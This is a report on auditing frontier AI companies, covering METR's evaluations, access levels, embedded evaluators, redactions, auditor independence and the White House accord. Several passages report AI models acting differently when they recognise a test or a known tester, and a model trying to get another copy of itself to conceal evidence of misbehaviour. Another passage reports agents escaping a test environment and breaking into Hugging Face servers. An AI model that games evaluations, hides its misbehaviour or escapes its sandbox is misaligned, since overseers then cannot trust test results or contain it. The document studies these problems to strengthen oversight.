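METR's public list of model evaluations has 15 entries. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were done without the developer's involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so evaluators need no permission to test them, but they do need a company's consent to examine its unreleased models or internal practices.

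Some engagements may never become public. Under its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the tests conducted with the reports published.

Selective publication can mislead the public even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 assessments and find serious problems in 8. If companies allow publication of all 12 favourable reports but only 3 of the 8 critical ones, the public sees 15 reports, of which 20 percent are critical, although the true figure is 40 percent.

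Companies sometimes allow criticism, as the review of Anthropic's report shows, but every published audit is one that a company allowed. Published audits therefore cannot show how often AI companies have serious safety problems, and they are even less informative about companies that have never given an evaluator access.

### Models that recognise a test

An auditor with full access can still get misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested. During a test for political flattery, which the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", the model replied that it would prefer the evaluators to be honest about what was happening.

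Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, studied in 2025 whether AI models can tell tests from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models had to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

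Suppose Corvane's model recognises 80 percent of an auditor's dangerous requests as tests. It refuses 99 percent of those, but only 85 percent of the requests it takes to be real. The auditor would measure:

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 85% ≈ 96%

Corvane passes the audit because its result meets the 95 percent it promised, but real users get dangerous answers 15 percent of the time. A back-check like those in Gujarat would not reveal this gap, because the model would also detect that the second laboratory's requests were tests.

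When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. But if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR does not think tests before release can settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

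Some results also depend on how the question is worded. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 23 models would admit to being AI. Among the text models, the wording of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in answers, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 percent. The results of an audit that uses only one wording may therefore reflect that wording more than the model.

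### Models that recognise the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who is using it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce on how models treat users they recognise. They created 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave two of Anthropic's Claude models each user's email address, name and occupation, much as Anthropic's coding tool may do with real users.

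For each identity, the models had four kinds of task, with 100 items in each setup. They predicted their own behaviour in a moral dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer and responded to a borderline harmful request. The user's identity should have made no difference to any of these. On average, though, the models treated the well-known AI figures differently from ordinary users:

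| Outcome | Difference from ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it predicted | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned first, in dilemmas | +4 percentage points |
| How often it reasoned first, on borderline requests | +10 percentage points |

These averages are small, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the identity was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effect. By chance, fewer than one would be expected in the top 10 on average.

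The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 gave her less confident predictions, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. When the researchers repeated the full study on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took 8 of the top 10 places, but Askell ranked 45th.

The bias is difficult to correct because its direction depends on the person. On borderline requests, Claude was 7 points less likely to treat Askell with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, another well-known AI figure. One auditor might overestimate how readily a model helps with dangerous requests while another underestimates it. An auditor could use invented names, as many tests do, but would then miss any behaviour that the model shows only towards real people.

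The written reasoning of older models sometimes mentioned recognising the user, in 64 percent of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In the latest GPT and Claude models the figure is below 3 percent, although their behaviour still changes. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested, and several of their measures record what a model predicts about itself, not what it does. Their results show that models can adjust to a tester without mentioning it in their reasoning, but they don't show that models use this to hide dangerous abilities.

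Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could combine sampling with tests, but sampling requires access to records of real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

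### Staff who talk to evaluators

Access to models and documents may not be enough for an audit. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can point out the document that matters or explain that a documented safeguard isn't used in practice, but they will do so only if they think it is safe.

A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about that. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026)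 reported that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

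The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email, which the company had once given her access to for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department had not done so.

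In a joint letter on 8 October, the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let evaluators work inside the company. METR still published some of its findings after the dismissals, in a 22 October review describing weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

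The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without revealing more. The three cases may also have different causes, since Wang's account involves email rather than METR. But whatever the true reasons, other employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke are safest telling evaluators as little as possible.

The election observers' Declaration forbids hosts from punishing anyone who talks to observers. An AI company could not extend that protection to everything its engineers might say, because they know secrets that a competitor or thief would want. But it could tell staff in writing what they may share with a particular evaluator and whom to ask if unsure.

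### Too few auditors

There would not be enough people to audit every AI company, even if all of them agreed to it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Experts who understand both advanced AI and a field such as biosecurity are especially rare. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in that role. By that standard, an auditor of Corvane would need specialists in model training, biology, cyberattacks and computer security, many of whom Corvane and its competitors would also like to hire.

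The few existing evaluators are already busy. Between March and early November 2026, METR announced on its website eight assessments or reviews concerning Anthropic or OpenAI, besides the Frontier Risk Report. METR does not accept payment for this work and relies on donations. It received about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore avoids the dependence on fees that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but it still relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research.

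Money can pay for more staff, but auditors also need the skills and security to handle a company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A newer group with less money might find it harder to protect a company's secrets, and a company that worries about theft has a legitimate reason to turn it away.

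## Proposed conditions for trusting an AI audit

Evaluators have so far negotiated their access to AI companies one agreement at a time. In 2026, researchers, evaluators and the head of one AI company proposed more general terms for what an auditor should see, who should pay, what the auditor may publish and who should check the auditor. Nobody has tested these expert proposals in a trial, but older monitoring regimes offer evidence on many of the individual conditions. By November 2026, two AI companies had begun to try some of these conditions.

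### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL), a grade from 1 to 4, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. Without this grade, two auditors could both report that a company keeps its promises after doing very different amounts of work. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, and level 4 involves continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company.

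| Level | What the auditor examines | What a reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | That the information is accurate and the main risks lie within that system |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | That the auditor saw the records that matter |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, practices and risks, taking still less for granted | That the company is not carrying out an elaborate deception |
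| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Little about the company's honesty |

AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They propose research and early pilots for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because nobody can yet carry out an audit at those levels.

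Suppose Corvane keeps a second copy of its model weights on a server that is missing from its access records. An AAL-1 auditor who counts 61 names in those records has counted correctly but will never learn of the server. An AAL-2 auditor who interviews engineers might hear about it. Only an AAL-4 auditor could confidently rule out such a server. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 were in the AAL-1 auditor's position.

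A grade helps only if readers notice it, so buyers and regulators would have to ask for a particular level. Tunisian voters found observers from the Arab League more credible than better-qualified ones from Europe and the United States. Someone buying an AI system might likewise be as impressed by the words "independently audited" on an AAL-1 report as on a higher-level one.

An audit's conclusion can also go out of date, because a developer may change a model, its filters or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor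 the parts that change fastest. Without such triggers, an outdated conclusion can last a long time, as when Pakistan kept the American aviation authority's top rating until a minister revealed the dubious pilot licences.

### What an evaluator gets to see

An auditor can reach a high assurance level only with enough access. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic in question. AEF-1 therefore bases access on what the evaluator needs, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance starts from the minimum the developer must provide. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of AEF-1.

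"Enough" still leaves much to negotiate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make the negotiation more precise with three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
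| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all internal data and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The value of the second level is easiest to see with a rare failure. Suppose Corvane's model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who makes 1,000 attempts will probably see nothing, because the chance of missing it every time is:

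0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Across a million real requests, though, the model would give that answer about 100 times. An evaluator with AL2 access can read the probability the model assigns to each successive word and multiply these probabilities to get the one-in-10,000 figure directly. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check, one exact wording at a time. Retraining the model, which requires AL3 access, can reveal abilities that its refusals hide.

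Evaluators' access to a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that often recognised its tests. More time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and rerun those that go wrong, but it may delay the release.

### The security risk of deeper access

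An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get around the filters, and a thief would value that knowledge. Even word probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

How much this matters depends on the evaluator's own security. Suppose each of the 61 people who can copy Corvane's weights has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

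1 − 0.999⁶¹ ≈ 5.9%

Adding six equally careful outside evaluators raises the overall chance of a leak to 6.5 percent. If each evaluator instead has a 1 percent chance of a leak because their employer's defences are weaker, the overall chance rises to 11.4 percent. The two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026 were minor, but they show that attackers are already interested in evaluators.

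Corvane could avoid most of this added risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting evaluators run their tests through an interface that returns internal data. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms for the most sensitive papers. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise documents too secret to share. But if Corvane's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the system it was auditing.

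Nuclear inspectors and the American accounting inspectors in China both gained access through such compromises, so secrecy looks like a weak reason to refuse AI auditors altogether. A better objection is that the safeguards take up skilled staff's time. Small developers may struggle to assign someone to look after their evaluators, as a large developer can.

### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026 the forum published an open letter with more demanding terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

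- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators may speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
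- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues even after such a conclusion.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Many signatories work for organisations that would gain from such rules. However, the conditions resemble those that election observers set for their hosts in 2005, after years of dealing with governments that tried to obstruct their work.

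The evidence for the independence condition is strong, but it points to a stricter rule than a ban on contingent fees. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor has reason to please a company that can hire someone else next year, as polluting plants in Gujarat could.

Evidence on using several evaluators is mixed. Competition improved the methods of high-quality election observers, but some governments have used disagreement among observers to blunt criticism. If Corvane picked five evaluators itself, it could quote only the most favorable one. The letter proposes that evaluators publish their disagreements, which would at least make selective quotation easier to expose.

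The exception for intellectual property could become very wide, because an AI company can call almost anything about how it trains models a trade secret. The time limit on redactions is therefore important. If redactions expired after a year, outsiders could check the auditor's reasoning, though by then the model would be several generations old.

### Protection from retaliation

A company can punish an evaluator for a harsh report by not inviting it back. This could hurt METR, which needs access to advanced models for its own research. The letter's ban on retaliation would cover such a refusal in principle, but the protections it lists concern lawsuits and funding. A fixed term of access that the company could not shorten because of a finding would protect evaluators better.

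Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for people who do safety research and audits in good faith. The protection would cover only those who follow established practice, so it would not excuse careless auditing. It would mainly help researchers who fear being sued for probing a product.

Neither proposal does much to protect the company's own employees. Under the letter, evaluators would have candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but only the evaluators would be protected from retaliation. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact, involves employees whom this protection would not cover. The election observers' declaration does protect people who speak to observers. An AI version of that declaration would need someone other than the company to decide what counts as a genuine leak.

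### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

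Amodei's plan has three steps, starting with embedded evaluators because the other two depend on them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. No company would want to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had, which is the problem Keohane's theory of mutual information describes.

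Under the proposal, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its employees have. The evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They report incidents and help assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

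An embedded evaluator can catch some things that an evaluator who visits only before a release would miss. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. They could notice a risky internal model months before its release, or learn that a documented safeguard no longer runs. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

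Anthropic committed itself without waiting for others. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace of progress.

Amodei also explains why he expects rivals to copy Anthropic's voluntary steps. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, scarce engineers could give AI companies a reason to accept audits, as aid donors gave governments a reason to accept election observers. The only evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in people believing that a leading safety-minded company improves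 the whole industry.

### What companies have put in place

The first pledges spread within days. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic. By 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum had also linked to calls for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind.

A pledge is a poor signal, because a company that plans to hide things can make one as easily as an honest company. The access a company later grants is more informative. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September. On 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. The team has desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face.

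On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for the first phase of its own scheme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord that several AI companies signed in late September. The scheme could be a step towards full access or a retreat from it. The dismissed researchers had feared, among other things, that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but the scheme includes METR.

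Companies began admitting embedded evaluators before anyone had agreed how they should work, as also happened with election observers. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

### Redactions

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR had moved into Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. EconoTimes added that Anthropic could still require some redactions. A report METR published in November shows how much the power to veto conclusions can differ from the power to require redactions.

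METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the October arrangement and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held roughly 15 interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

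METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmark scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. An outside scientist would want to see the evidence before choosing among these figures. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work.

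That is a plausible reason, especially as Amodei wants the industry to slow down. Redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its June agreement with OpenAI was weaker, because it let the company block some conclusions entirely. Aviation auditors made a similar improvement when they began to name the countries that kept their audit results secret. Readers who know that a report has a gap can lower their confidence in it.

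The right to redact did not keep METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Evidence or verdicts

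Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, questions whether anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. She thinks evaluators should instead investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

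If evaluators published their evidence, other companies could copy safety practices that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, so a company can choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Published evidence makes this kind of auditor shopping harder because customers can see how thorough the investigation was.

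Older audits support this. Past checks exposed weak monitors by counting how often observers criticised bad elections, taking a second set of pollution readings and reviewing auditors' working papers. Each check needed information beyond the monitor's conclusion. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR itself did not publish the prompts it used in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

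Her argument applies less well to promises about conduct. An auditor can determine today whether 40 people or 61 can copy Corvane's weights, without a mature science of AI risk.

### Cultural capture

Evaluators may soften a report even if the company doesn't pressure them. If they share an office, friends and jargon with the people they inspect, they can come to see problems the way those people do. This is usually called cultural capture.

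*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet the same standard. The article also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. In this respect METR differs from a bank supervisor, which the bank has no power to dismiss.

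METR's published work is partial evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company it reviews. METR took no fee, found that one Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and later questioned whether another company threshold still held. But Anthropic consented to the publication of each criticism, and outsiders don't know what an evaluator with fewer ties to the company would have written.

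The evidence on returning factory auditors suggests that familiarity has a modest effect. But those auditors were visitors, while embedded evaluators will spend months among the people they assess. The worst precedent is Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX. The crucial difference is that another organisation hires and promotes embedded evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before people move from an AI company to an auditor, or back again. This would address the most obvious temptation, a future job with the company under audit, but it would also shrink an already small pool of experts. Rotating staff has fewer drawbacks. If two of METR's six embedded staff changed places with colleagues every few months, the team would keep most of its knowledge and regularly gain someone who had not yet made friends at the company.

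### Who pays and who chooses

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic explains that neither exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

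This arrangement appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against auditors having other significant business with the company they audit. In ISO's terms, Accenture is closer to a second-party auditor, because it buys from the company it inspects. As a large customer, Accenture has some reason to find faults in a product it depends on, but it also helps other businesses adopt AI, and a frightening report could put them off.

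Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to weaken a developer's hold over its auditor:

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lottery | Companies could not pick a lenient auditor | Very few auditors are qualified |
| Ratings based on repeat checks | Lenient auditors would lose money or reputation | Many AI risks have no agreed measurement |
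| A pooled fund | No company would pay its own auditor | Large contributors could press the fund's managers |
| Public auditors | The state would employ the auditor | Governments favour some companies and countries |
| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors could not enter the market | Competent auditors could still want repeat business |
| An audit standards board | Someone would inspect the auditors' work | Inspections find poor audits after the fact |

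Assignment has the best evidence behind it, since the Gujarat trial combined it with central payment, repeat checks and bonuses, and cut false reports by four-fifths. The earlier signalling example shows why it could work even before auditors improve. Suppose half the available auditors are strict, with a detection probability of 0.8, and half are lenient, with a probability of 0.1. A cheating company that can choose takes a lenient one and expects to gain 7.5. If it must accept an auditor at random, the average detection probability is 0.45 and its expected result is:

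10 − 25 × 0.45 = −1.25

The cheat now expects to lose from an audit. If it would lose even more by refusing one, as in the example, keeping the promise is worthwhile at any cost up to 11.25, compared with 2.5 before, even though the auditors are no more honest. A lottery would be harder to run in AI, where only a handful of auditors may be qualified to assess biological risk and some of them may work for a rival. But even a random choice among three suitable auditors would stop the company from choosing its favourite.

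A pooled fund would work best if contributions were compulsory. If Corvane voluntarily provided 40 percent of the money, it could threaten to stop after a bad report, and the fund's managers would know it. METR avoids payment by the companies by relying on donations, but its donors can also withdraw support.

Kelley's findings on election observers from intergovernmental organisations suggest that public auditors are not necessarily stricter than private ones. The American and British institutes have found serious flaws in OpenAI's products, but OpenAI wanted to fix them. A government that relies on a developer for its defence might be slower to publish evidence that the developer had broken a promise.

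### Checking the auditors

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in biological risk would not also need expertise in computer security. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient audit.

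Accreditation alone has a poor record. Gujarat's auditors all held certificates that the regulator could revoke, and many still filed false reports. A certificate shows that an auditor can do good work, but it doesn't provide a financial incentive to do it.

Brundage and colleagues therefore also want their "auditor of auditors", a non-profit version of the PCAOB for AI. The government would have final approval of its standards, which would give the body public authority, but it could update its methods faster than a ministry could. The body could punish a poor auditor by withdrawing its accreditation.

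The PCAOB's experience supports regular inspection of auditors, but suggests that inspection is more reliable at revealing bad auditing than at ending it. The board's first inspections in China exposed weak work that outsiders could not have detected from the audit reports. Yet twenty years after Congress created the board, about 40 percent of the audits it reviewed were still deficient. The board picks risky audits to inspect, so the average audit is probably better.

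An AI board would also have to define a deficient audit. It could easily establish that an auditor never ran a test or left a paying client out of its disclosures, but it would have more difficulty faulting an auditor for judging a model safe when competent people disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest a smaller first step that needs no new law, in which philanthropists, insurers, investors and AI companies fund public studies of the quality of existing audits.

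### Neutrality and political trust

Some evaluators face suspicion because of what they believe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked several for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. A politician who thinks such fears are exaggerated may expect these evaluators to be biased toward finding danger. Gyges, by contrast, worries that METR is too friendly to AI companies. Commercial auditors such as Accenture avoid the complaint about effective altruism, but they have clients and revenue that depend on the spread of AI.

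No evaluator is likely to seem neutral to everyone, but a known bias does less harm than a hidden one because readers can allow for it. In the earlier example of 100 AI companies, 60 honest and 40 cheating, an alarmist auditor might accuse 90 percent of the cheats but also, wrongly, 30 percent of the honest companies. A lenient auditor might accuse only 10 percent of the cheats and none of the honest companies.

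| Auditor | Share honest among companies with clean reports | Share cheating among accused companies |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 91% | 67% |
| Lenient | 62.5% | 100% |

An audit finding is stronger evidence when it goes against the auditor's usual leaning, especially when an alarmist auditor reports no problems. People who think METR is inclined to alarm should find it reassuring when METR agrees that a risk is low, and a public warning from Accenture about its own supplier would be hard to dismiss. Readers can adjust for an auditor's leaning only if they know who funds it, what else it sells and where its staff used to work.

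## Laws and pledges: how far audits are now required

In December 2026, most AI companies that allowed outside audits or evaluations still did so by choice. Illinois was the only American state with a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's and New York's frontier AI laws make developers publish safety information but don't require an independent audit. Six companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, and a European code of practice calls for developers to involve outside evaluators in testing their riskiest models.

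These laws and pledges show what lawmakers and companies are willing to say they expect. They are weaker evidence of what anyone believes, because a company may sign a pledge to prevent a stricter law. They also do not show whether companies comply, and some of the duties have not yet taken effect.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
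| Who has duties | Six companies that signed | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Mainly the same large developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What outsiders check | Whether safety controls work | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own safety framework | Nothing compulsory | A model's most serious risks |
| Who checks | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | An auditor the company hires, with no financial interest in it | Nobody, unless the company chooses | Qualified evaluators the company finds |
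| How often | No interval or completion date | Every year from 2028 | No set interval | For each new model, with exceptions |
| What gets published | Auditors report to the board | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The company's own framework and model reports | Summaries, where needed to manage risks |
| What follows a bad finding | The board committee sees to repairs | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines only for breaking the law's own rules | Possible fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue under the AI Act |

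### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in the accord:

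- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

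The phrase "auditor or evaluator" gives companies a lot of choice in how they comply. An evaluator could test one model thoroughly without checking whether the company kept its promises. OpenAI has already presented its agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. An auditor hired by the December deadline might therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against.

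Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit report a year later.

The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The signing left open what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

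Even so, rivals that disagree sharply about the dangers of AI have now endorsed outside checks in the same document. If one of them dropped its auditor, journalists and customers would have good reason to ask why. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and whether anyone expects them to explain why will be better evidence of an emerging norm than the six signatures are.

### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

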